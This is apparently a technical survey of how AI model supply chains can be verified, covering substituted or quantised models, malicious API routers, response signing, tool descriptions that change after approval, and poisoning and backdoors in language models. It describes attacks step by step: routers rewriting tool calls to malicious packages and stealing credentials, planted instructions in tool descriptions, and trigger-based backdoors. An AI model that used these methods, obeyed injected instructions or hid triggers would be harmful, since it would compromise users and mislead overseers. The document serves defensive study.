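A dishonest supplier can force the customer to collect many more answers for the test by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If the supplier diverts a share q of the requests, the measured difference between the answers shrinks in proportion to q. Random noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so the customer needs about 1/q² times as many answers, or 100 times as many if the supplier diverts one request in ten. The supplier might also recognise the test prompts and send those to the genuine model. Customers should therefore take their test prompts from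 real work and change them regularly, although this means collecting new reference answers.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the weights can make a better check by running the model again on the same input. If the supplier discloses the seed, the number its software used to generate the random choices, the auditor can predict each token (the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step) and compare it with the one the customer received. Because the auditor already has the complete answer, the model can process all its tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one.

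Rounding differences keep honest recomputations from matching perfectly, as they do with honest conversions of a model. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses. The auditor therefore has to count mismatches or measure their size. Suppose honest servers disagree with the auditor on 2% of tokens and a server with a heavily quantised model disagrees on 10%. A 300-token answer would then have about 6 mismatches from an honest server and 30 from the other. If mismatches occur independently, a limit of 15 would separate the two almost every time.

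In line with this reasoning, the method in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) distinguished a 4-bit quantised model from the correct one with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. If the supplier also sends a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough for the same result. An auditor who checks millions of answers still has to measure how often honest servers exceed the chosen limit, because an AUC of 0.999 doesn't mean a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

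The auditor can recompute a random 1% of the answers. Like spot checks of a converted file, this finds widespread changes but easily misses rare ones. If a supplier has detectably altered 300 answers, the auditor has a 95% chance of examining at least one of them. A single altered answer, sent to one chosen customer, would go unchecked 99% of the time. The supplier must also commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check, for example by publishing the root of a hash tree over each hour's answers.

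Recomputation doesn't depend on the chip manufacturer's certificates. It can reveal a damaged weight or an altered instruction in GPU memory if the fault changes the sampled answers and the auditor uses a different machine. For a closed model, the supplier must let an independent auditor run a copy of the weights, which increases the risk of theft. The supplier could keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to an attested machine at the auditor's site, but the check would then depend on the chip manufacturer. A supplier can avoid both problems by recomputing its own answers on separate hardware. That would help it find faulty memory and dishonest employees, but customers would have to trust its report.

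## Protecting messages between users, agents and model providers

Even if a provider runs the right model on an unaltered machine, somebody can change the answer on its way to the user. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, prevents this on a direct connection. But it protects messages only between two neighbouring machines, and many requests to AI models pass through three or more.

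### What TLS guarantees, and where it ends

When a program connects to a server over TLS, the server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two machines then agree on fresh secret keys and encrypt everything they send. Each encrypted record carries an authentication tag that depends on its contents and its position in the sequence. Someone who controls the network between the machines can't read the messages, and the receiver will detect if that person alters, repeats or reorders them.

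These guarantees cover only one connection. A router is a service that forwards requests and responses between a user's software and one or more model providers. It uses one connection to the user and another to the provider, decrypting each message that arrives on one and encrypting it again for the other. While a message is decrypted, the router's operator can read and rewrite all of it. The operator doesn't have to break any encryption, because the user entered the router's address in the agent's settings.

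Developers use routers to lower costs, reach many providers with one key, switch to a substitute when a model is unavailable, and get access from regions that a provider doesn't serve (Crosley, 2026, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*). OpenRouter, one of the largest routers, reports more than 10 million users and over 300 trillion tokens a month (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *VeriRouter*). Most agents support routers. Among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, 25 were agents and chat programs that could sensibly offer a choice of endpoint, and 23 of those did (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rewriting the Response Path*).

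Routers can also forward requests to other routers. In an example Crosley quotes, a developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets it from an aggregator that uses OpenRouter, which contacts the company running the model. The developer chose only the reseller and can't see the rest of the chain.

### One request and one tool call

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a feature that needs an extra software package, and the agent uses a dishonest router.

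1. The agent's software combines the programmer's request with the system prompt, the tool descriptions and some files from the project. It encrypts all this for the router.
2. The router decrypts the request. Its operator can copy any passwords in the files, delete one of the programmer's instructions, or choose a cheaper model. The router then encrypts the request for the provider.
3. The model replies with a sentence of explanation and a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here it is a command to install the package.
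4. The router decrypts the reply and replaces the package's name with a similar one that an attacker has registered. It encrypts the altered reply for the programmer's computer.
5. The agent's software finds a valid TLS tag and a correctly formatted tool call. It runs the command, perhaps after asking the programmer, who would have to notice the wrong name.

The provider's log contains one package name and the programmer's log another, but normally nobody compares them.

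### The study of 428 routers

In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues published *Your Agent Is Mine*, the first systematic study of whether routers do this. They bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to Crosley, the researchers opened an account with each router, connected a coding agent in an isolated test environment, and gave it tasks that involved commands, files and package installations. They executed every tool call the router returned and monitored network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate AI agent then reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a router as tampering only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control. They also sent canary credentials through the routers. These are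 real, monitored keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any later use shows that someone copied them.

| What happened | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls came back with malicious changes | 1 | 8 |
| Tampering occurred only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used planted Amazon cloud credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

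One of the two selective routers began tampering only after 50 requests. The other tampered only with projects in the programming languages Rust or Go, and only when the agent ran commands without asking its user. A short test would have missed both. Other routers may have tampered only under conditions that the researchers never met, so the count of nine is a minimum.

The table doesn't show whether paid routers are safer than free ones. The rates are 3.6% for paid routers (1 of 28) and 2% for free ones (8 of 400), but with so few paid routers, their true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. No paid router misused the credentials, but this is also weak evidence that they are safer. If paid routers misused credentials as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would still contain no case about 30% of the time.

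The researchers tested no large commercial services, so the study has no rate for them. It mentions OpenRouter, Amazon Bedrock and Azure only as background. Most of the routers tested came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. The study did not cover companies' internal routers. A large service has the same technical ability to tamper, but more to lose if customers catch it.

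An honest router can also forward requests to a dishonest or badly protected one. To test this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys. About 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic soon passed through them, including 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with 99 exposed credentials. In 401 of these sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval. The researchers could have changed those commands, and the users probably didn't know the decoys existed.

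Users can filter tool calls on their own computers, but they don't have the model's original calls to compare them with. In the study's synthetic tests, a filter that allowed only listed websites and packages blocked all the malicious calls and 1% of harmless ones. It blocked nothing when the attacker knew about the filter and used an allowed website. A program that looked for unusual commands flagged 89% of simple changes but only about half of the disguised ones. Such filters are worth having for an agent that runs commands unattended, but they can't show that a tool call came from the model.

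### LiteLLM: when the router's software is altered

Some companies avoid third-party routers by running their own, often with the open-source program LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python registry PyPI. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the compromise to PyPI, found that the malicious code stole credentials and spread to clusters of servers.

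Accounts of the cause differ. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) attributes the attack to "dependency confusion", in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of an internal one with the same name. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces it to Trivy, a security scanner the project ran in its release process. Crosley adds that the attackers used the Trivy compromise to steal a token for publishing on PyPI. LiteLLM's explanation is more credible, since the malicious versions appeared under the project's own name.

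The accounts also disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, but the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* shows PyPI blocking downloads at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first malicious version appeared. A company checking whether it installed one should use the longer period.

The attackers' code could reach every request and response on an affected router. These accounts report theft, but none describes altered tool calls. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a package containing the program and everything it needs) were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components instead of fetching the latest ones. LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* (2026) reports that staff and an outside firm checked the last 20 versions and found no signs of compromise.

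Even an authentic copy of a router program can have security flaws. LiteLLM, for example, fixed one that let any user with a valid login make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. A company that runs its own router therefore still has a machine in the middle that can change its messages.

### Signing from end to end

If the provider signs its response and the user's software checks the signature, a router can still read and forward the message but can't change it unnoticed. Email already works this way under a standard called DKIM. The sender's mail server signs selected parts of a message, and the recipient's server checks the signature, no matter how many machines forwarded the message.

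Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign the model's name, the tool's name and arguments, the reason the model stopped, and a nonce, a random value that the user's software chose for this request. Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c. For a request q and a set of tool calls c, the provider signs

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

where s identifies the session, t is the number of the turn in the conversation, and κ converts a message into a standard form before hashing. The user's software calculates the same values from the request it sent and the tool calls it received, and it runs nothing unless they match.

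Including the request in the signature exposes tampering that a signature on the response alone would miss. Suppose the user writes "clean up the test database, and leave the production database alone", and the router removes the second half. The model might then issue a tool call that deletes both databases, and the provider's signature on that call would be genuine. But the provider would have signed the digest of the shortened request, which wouldn't match the digest of the request the user sent.

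The session and turn numbers prevent replays. A signed command to delete a temporary folder might be correct at turn 3 but harmful at turn 9, when the folder contains new work. If the router resends the command at turn 9, its turn number won't match the current turn.

Providers often stream long answers in pieces, which a router could drop or rearrange. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a hash chain for this, which works like the extendable registers in remote attestation. In simplified form, with r as the digest of the request and nonce, and mᵢ as the i-th piece:

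c₀ = H(r)

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ mᵢ))

The provider signs the last value. Suppose the answer arrives in three pieces, "Delete the old backup", "but only after" and "the new one has passed its test". If the router drops the last two, the user's software calculates c₁, which doesn't match the c₃ that the provider signed. Swapping, adding or altering pieces also changes the result. The agent has to wait for the final signature before it acts, but this is a minor drawback because it can't run half a command anyway.

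A router could also delete the signature and make it appear that the provider doesn't sign. The user's software therefore needs information in advance about which providers sign and with which keys. Luo and colleagues have the software fetch this information directly from the provider, or include it in the installation file if all traffic has to pass through the router. The router can then avoid the check only by no longer forwarding messages, which the user will notice.

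### Why signing everything rejected honest messages

Honest routers often reformat messages. A router might receive the tool call {"tool": "delete", "file": "old.txt"} and forward it as {"file": "old.txt", "tool": "delete"}. Both have the same meaning, but their bytes differ, so a signature on the first is invalid for the second.

Luo and colleagues measured this problem in May 2026 with new-api, a popular open-source router that they ran themselves. They took 439 pairs of original and altered responses to programming tasks and varied which parts the provider signed. Signing the whole response's raw bytes failed if the router reordered even one field. Signing the explanatory text along with the tool calls caused rejections whenever the router reformatted that text. Signing only the fields that determine what the agent does (each tool call's identifier, name and arguments, their order, and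 the reason the model stopped) caught every alteration and rejected no legitimate response.

In a separate test, sign-c accepted all 694 honest responses from a set of office, banking and travel tasks. The true rate of false rejections is therefore probably below about 0.4%, which could still mean four a day for an agent that receives 1,000 responses daily. These tests covered only reordered fields and changed spacing, not routers that reassemble a streamed answer or convert it between providers' formats, which commercial routers do constantly. Signing the action fields is clearly better than signing raw bytes, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work with every honest router.

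The experiment also demonstrated an attack that such signatures could prevent. The researchers had the router change one part of the code that an agent was about to save, leaving the program working but insecure. On one set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. To hide the change, the router used the same model to rewrite the surrounding text. The statistical test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin used on Llama services flagged 54.2% of these runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A customer could therefore learn from the test that something was wrong with the service, but not which command the router had changed.

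Signing only the tool calls leaves the text unprotected. This is acceptable for an agent that acts on its tool calls, but not for a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug dose. Guan's method puts the complete response into a standard format before signing it, so the signature stays valid if fields are reordered, but not if the router rewrites the text or divides it differently. A provider could sign the tool calls and the text separately, so that a harmless change to the text wouldn't block a valid action.

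### Routers that need to edit

Some routers change the content of messages as well as their format. A company's router may remove customers' names before a request leaves the company, add safety instructions, or insert passages from internal documents. A strict signature check would reject messages changed in any of these ways.

Guan proposes a signed receipt for each edit. The router signs a statement that it changed a request with digest r into one with digest r′, and the provider signs a response to r′. The user's software accepts the result only if it trusts that router to make changes. This suits a company that runs its own router. The receipt identifies who made the edit but doesn't show whether the edit was reasonable.

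An independent router may want to keep its added instructions secret. Yao and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An auditor first approves a set of instructions. For each request, the router proves that it kept the user's messages and added only approved text. The router can also prove that it chose the model according to its approved rules. This added 4.08 seconds to each turn, or 14%, but only 0.11 seconds if the router kept the same model for the whole conversation. The user still has to rely on the auditor's judgement, and on providers to sign their responses and not conspire with the router.

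*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) puts the router's program in a trusted execution environment, without relying on the provider. The user's software checks by remote attestation that this program forwards messages faithfully. The router's operator sees only encrypted data, so the method also protects passwords in requests, which a signature on the response can't do. However, it has the weaknesses of attestation, including the risk of stolen attestation keys. It is probably the best option for a router operator whose providers refuse to sign responses.

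### Cost and incentives

Computing time is a poor reason for a provider not to sign its responses. In Luo and colleagues' test, signing, encryption and checking together took a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the time the model needed to answer. Signing alone took 57 microseconds, so signing a million responses would take about a minute of computing. Yao and colleagues measured 3.84 milliseconds for a similar certificate.

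A provider's signature shows that the provider vouches for a response, but not that the advertised model wrote it. FlashProve, a research prototype Anthropic released in November 2026, can prove that mathematically. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing it took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That may be practical for occasional audits, but not for every message.

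Providers' incentives better explain the lack of signatures. A customer can show a signed response to a court or a newspaper, and the provider can't deny having sent it. The response would also document which version of a model the provider claimed to be running. The customers most exposed to tampering have often chosen a cheap or unofficial router, and a provider may see tampering there as the customer's problem.

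Providers also have reason to sign, because people blame them when an unofficial service substitutes a worse model under their name. Guan cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models and that researchers had used in 187 papers. Nearly 46% of the endpoints tested failed an identity check.

Providers that are wary of issuing receipts could instead send an authentication code made with a key that only they and the customer hold. The code reveals tampering to the customer but proves nothing to anyone else. Users have asked for both tamper detection and proof they can show to others. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign replies so that routers can't alter them. A shared key would be enough for that. In another post there, also titled *Feature request*, a user wants to prove to others that OpenAI returned a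 particular output, which requires a signature or a confirmation page run by OpenAI.

### Who signs responses today

No major provider appears to sign its responses. Liu and colleagues knew of none that did in April 2026. They tested four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, and none checked whether tool calls were authentic. In March, meawoppl argued in *Sign your outputs* (2026) that every major lab could start signing immediately with existing technology. In November, Anthropic still wrote that users cannot check whether a response came from the model a developer names, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). The company has not announced plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

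Some smaller companies do sign requests and responses. Phala's *Verify signature* describes receipts that contain digests of the exact request and response, signed by a router running in attested hardware. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every response, covering a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined without separators. Because there are no separators, someone could move the last sentence of the prompt to the start of the output, and the signature would still be valid. The customer would notice, because they know their own prompt, but a third party who saw only the forged version would not. Signing the digest of each part separately would fix this.

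### Tool descriptions and skills that change after approval

An agent also receives text from its tools' suppliers, often as tool descriptions sent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside programs. The user approves a tool once, but its supplier can send a different description in the next session. A calendar tool's new description might include an instruction to forward appointments to an outside address. A signature from the model provider doesn't reveal the change, because the model did produce the resulting tool call.

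Agent skills can change in the same way. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, cite a marketplace with more than 631,000 skills and no compulsory security review. They add that a skill's text enters the model's context without an integrity check. One malicious entry in a shared registry can reach every agent that automatically installs skills from it, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

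Pinning digests lets the agent's software detect changes to approved tools. When the user approves a tool, the software stores a digest of its complete description, including the name and parameter list. For a skill, it stores a manifest of every file in the folder. It repeats the calculation before each use, and if anything differs, it blocks the tool or skill and shows the user what changed. The digests must be stored where the agent can't write, or a manipulated agent could approve the new version.

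Pinning digests becomes tiresome when updates are frequent. If an agent has 30 skills that each change once a month, the user would have to approve an update about once a day, and most users would soon click "yes" without reading. The software could instead pin the publisher's public key and accept any update signed with it. This is more convenient but doesn't protect against a stolen signing key. Pinned digests are better for tools that can spend money, run commands or read private files, and pinned keys are probably sufficient for the rest.

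Pinning a tool's description also does not detect changes to the program behind it. The supplier of a remote calendar service can change what the service does with the data without changing its description. A skill can keep the same files but download new instructions whenever it runs, so a reviewer should reject skills that do this or pin the downloaded files too. Because the agent sends its tool descriptions to the model with each request, a router could alter them after the check on the user's computer. The request digest that the provider signs therefore has to cover the tool descriptions as well as the user's words.

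## Poisoned data and hidden behaviour that pass every signature check

Suppose an attacker posts harmful text on the web, and a developer trains a model on it and signs the finished weights. Every customer who checks the signature will get a valid result, and remote attestation will confirm that the server loaded the signed weights. The model is authentic, because it is the one its developer released, but it isn't trustworthy, because it was trained on the attacker's text.

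The attacker in this example used poisoning, which means planting content in training data or in an agent's stored memory to change later behaviour.

### How few documents an attacker needs

In earlier poisoning experiments, researchers usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

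The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training text at random points. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, three for each combination of model size, amount of training text and number of poisoned documents. Half of the models read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, read either half or twice that amount.

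The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents in 0.1% of the text |
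|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

A developer who judges poisoned data by its percentage of the training set will therefore underestimate the danger. If 99.99% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text is clean, the remaining 0.01% can still hold about 15,000 poisoned documents, 60 times as many as the attack needed. A larger dataset also gives an attacker more places to plant text, while the attack still needs about the same amount of it.

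Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have exposed them.

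The experiments don't show that 250 documents could take over a leading model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than secretly sending out data, and that the largest model in the study was far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training developers do before release. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The study is strong evidence against measuring the risk as a percentage, but weak evidence about how many documents a complete attack on a commercial model would take.

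### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

A customer who can't rule out poisoned data may not be able to find a backdoor by examining the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical examination can detect a backdoor, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. An honest company runs the agreed training algorithm and delivers a classifier h, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). A dishonest company runs a different algorithm, which produces a classifier h̃ and a secret backdoor key bk. With the key, the company can turn any application x into a very similar one that gets the opposite answer:

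x′ = Activate(x; bk), with h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

It could then sell refused applicants advice on which digits of the loan amount to change.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest classifier from an honest one. For every test D that runs in polynomial time, the difference

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

has to be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c as the size n of the problem grows. A test with unlimited computing time might still succeed.

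Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions, which differ in what the tester can see:

| | Tester can only send inputs | Tester can read all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard or, for the other kind of network, a problem about finding hidden patterns in random data |
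| What an outsider learns from triggered inputs | Nothing that helps to make new ones | For the lattice version, how to trigger the backdoor on any input |

Nearly all modern cryptography, including digital signatures, depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. To hide a backdoor from a tester who can only send inputs, a dishonest company can add a signature check to the classifier. The classifier then treats one part of every input as a digital signature on the rest, and if the signature is valid, it gives the answer the company wants. Only the holder of the private key can sign an input, so a tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Someone who read the weights might notice the added check.

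Hiding a backdoor from a tester who can read the weights takes a different method. In the networks concerned, the training algorithm draws the first layer of weights at random and never changes them. The dishonest company draws weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern is as hard as a problem called continuous learning with errors. The solver gets many pairs (y, z), where y is a random vector, and has to decide whether each z is just a random number between 0 and 1 or comes from the formula

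z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

with a fixed number γ, the same secret vector s every time and a small random error e. Whoever knows s can make a small change to an input that flips the sign of every hidden unit, and with it the classifier's answer. The results on structured lattices that Anthropic published in November 2026 don't directly undermine this assumption, which concerns arbitrary lattices.

In this version the company can run the agreed algorithm on exactly the data the bank supplied, because it only has to tamper with the random numbers. A signed dataset and a signed training program would both pass inspection, so the bank would also need to control the random numbers.

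The theorem doesn't show that any model in use has a backdoor, or that every backdoor is undetectable. The version for testers who can read the weights covers small networks whose first layer is never trained. A language model has many layers, and gradient descent adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this version a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Their signature-based backdoor can survive it, because they found a way to build a network that gradient descent doesn't change.

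The bank may also be able to disable an undetectable backdoor. If it runs each application through the model several times, adding different random noise each time, and averages the answers, a tiny change to the loan amount can no longer reverse the decision. But the bank has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and a company that knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that needs larger changes.

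### Why poisoned text can't hide a backdoor this well

An attacker who can only plant training examples has fewer options than the dishonest company in the theorem. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such an attacker can't install a backdoor whose trigger rule is easy for the model to learn but impossible for a defender to work out. If poisoning installs a backdoor, then the training program has learned the trigger rule from a set S of labelled examples. A defender with as many examples can run the same program:

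h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Here B indicates whether the backdoor in the trained model fires on input x, so h_S is a working copy of the attacker's rule. If that rule were too hard for the defender to learn, it would also have been too hard for the model to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the poisoned models learned the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Attacker and defender also did about equally well on three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words as triggers.

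The result helps only a defender who has labelled examples of the trigger. Someone who holds 250 inputs that set off a backdoor already knows that the backdoor exists, so the theorem is more useful after an incident, when investigators want to know what else could set it off. Kaneko used an existing search method to get usable examples from the backdoored models, as long as the trigger combined no more than eight strings. However, the search required knowing what output the attacker wanted. The proof also doesn't apply to an insider who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers.

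### What Microsoft's scanner finds

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the attacker's aim. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well. The scanner needs the model's files but doesn't train anything:

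1. Make the model repeat its training data. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Find repeated fragments. The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that occur most often.
3. Score each fragment as a possible trigger. A real trigger makes the model's output less random and very different from its normal output. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence each new token, so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
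4. Return a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive.

Microsoft reports that the scanner works on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and has a low false-positive rate, but the announcement doesn't give the rate. The exact rate would matter to a model hub. Suppose a hub scans 100,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor, and the scanner finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would find nine backdoored models and flag about 1,000 clean ones. Because the scanner also returns a suspected trigger for each flagged model, a reviewer can test the trigger and quickly dismiss most of the false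 alarms.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, such as a fixed sentence. Microsoft found it harder to reconstruct triggers that make a model write insecure code, because the output differs each time. The scanner may also miss triggers that a developer has added as a fingerprint to identify its own model, and it can't scan a model that customers reach only through an API.

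Triggers that depend on meaning are probably a more serious gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have set it off. This tested only whether models leak their triggers, not the complete scanner, but the later steps can't recover a trigger that never appears in the leaked text.

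Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers, such as "the year is 2028", from the harmful behaviour alone. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Searches tended instead to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

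### What TrojAI found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, IARPA, started in 2020. Competing teams built detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast and works well on small models if the detector has similar models for comparison, but it gets worse as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models.

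In a round for language models in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.0. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the test set contained only six clean and six poisoned models. Random scores would separate these perfectly once in 924 attempts, so the detectors had clearly learned something. But a detector that correctly clears all six clean models could still have a long-run false-positive rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence.

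The poisoned models in that round were also easy to detect because every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst was about the same as random guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, less reliable backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

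An unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker. If a trigger works only 20% of the time and the attacker can try it 20 times, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

Clean models caused false alarms too. A model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. A detector's alarm may therefore correctly indicate a weakness without being evidence that somebody planted it.

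Reliably removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. The methods TrojAI tested can make a trigger less effective, but they cannot guarantee that the model is clean. Once a backdoor is confirmed, returning to a version trained before the poisoned data arrived is probably safer than repairing the current one. TrojAI's detection rounds did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or agents. According to its final report, traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's largest language models.

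### The case for controlling the data

These findings support an argument for paying more attention to where data comes from:

1. A valid signature doesn't show that a model was safe when somebody signed it.
2. Testing a model's behaviour can't show that it has no backdoor.
3. Inspecting its weights can't show this either.
4. Controlling who can add training data, and recording where the data came from, makes a backdoor less likely.
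5. Assurance about a model therefore has to come partly from control over its data and from provenance.

The claim about signatures follows from how they work, but the claim about behaviour tests needs more support. If a tester runs n random prompts and sees no harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers on similar prompts is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a million prompts, that is about three in a million. But the attacker chooses the prompt and needs only one that works. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. A tester who tried a million of them every second would need about a billion years to try them all.

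That calculation overstates how hard it is to find carelessly made backdoors, some of which respond to a single token. Red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a model misbehave) is therefore worth doing and will sometimes find a backdoor, but it can't show that a model has none.

The claim about inspecting weights has the weakest support. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for special networks. For language models, the evidence is that current methods fail in realistic tests, and better ones may be developed. Even an imperfect scan is useful. Suppose 1% of models from some source have a backdoor and a scanner finds 80% of backdoors. After a clean scan, the probability of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.2%. If the scanner can't detect the kind of backdoor used, the probability stays at about 1%.

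Controlling the data helps more with some kinds of data than others. A fine-tuning set may have a few thousand examples from known contributors, so a company can require every contributor to sign their work, have a second person review it, and limit how many examples one person can add. A dishonest contractor with a valid account can still add poisoned examples, but the record will show who added them.

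Text from the open web is much harder to control, and filtering it makes poisoning harder but not impossible. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 25,000 instead of 250. Those 25,000 documents would still be only 0.016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning study.

Even complete control over the data would not stop a company that tampers with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, or that several servers could generate them together so that one honest server is enough. The company would also have to prove that it ran the agreed training program, which currently takes much more computing than the training. This solution suits a customer who only rents computing power, but it doesn't yet work for one who also relies on the company to design the training.

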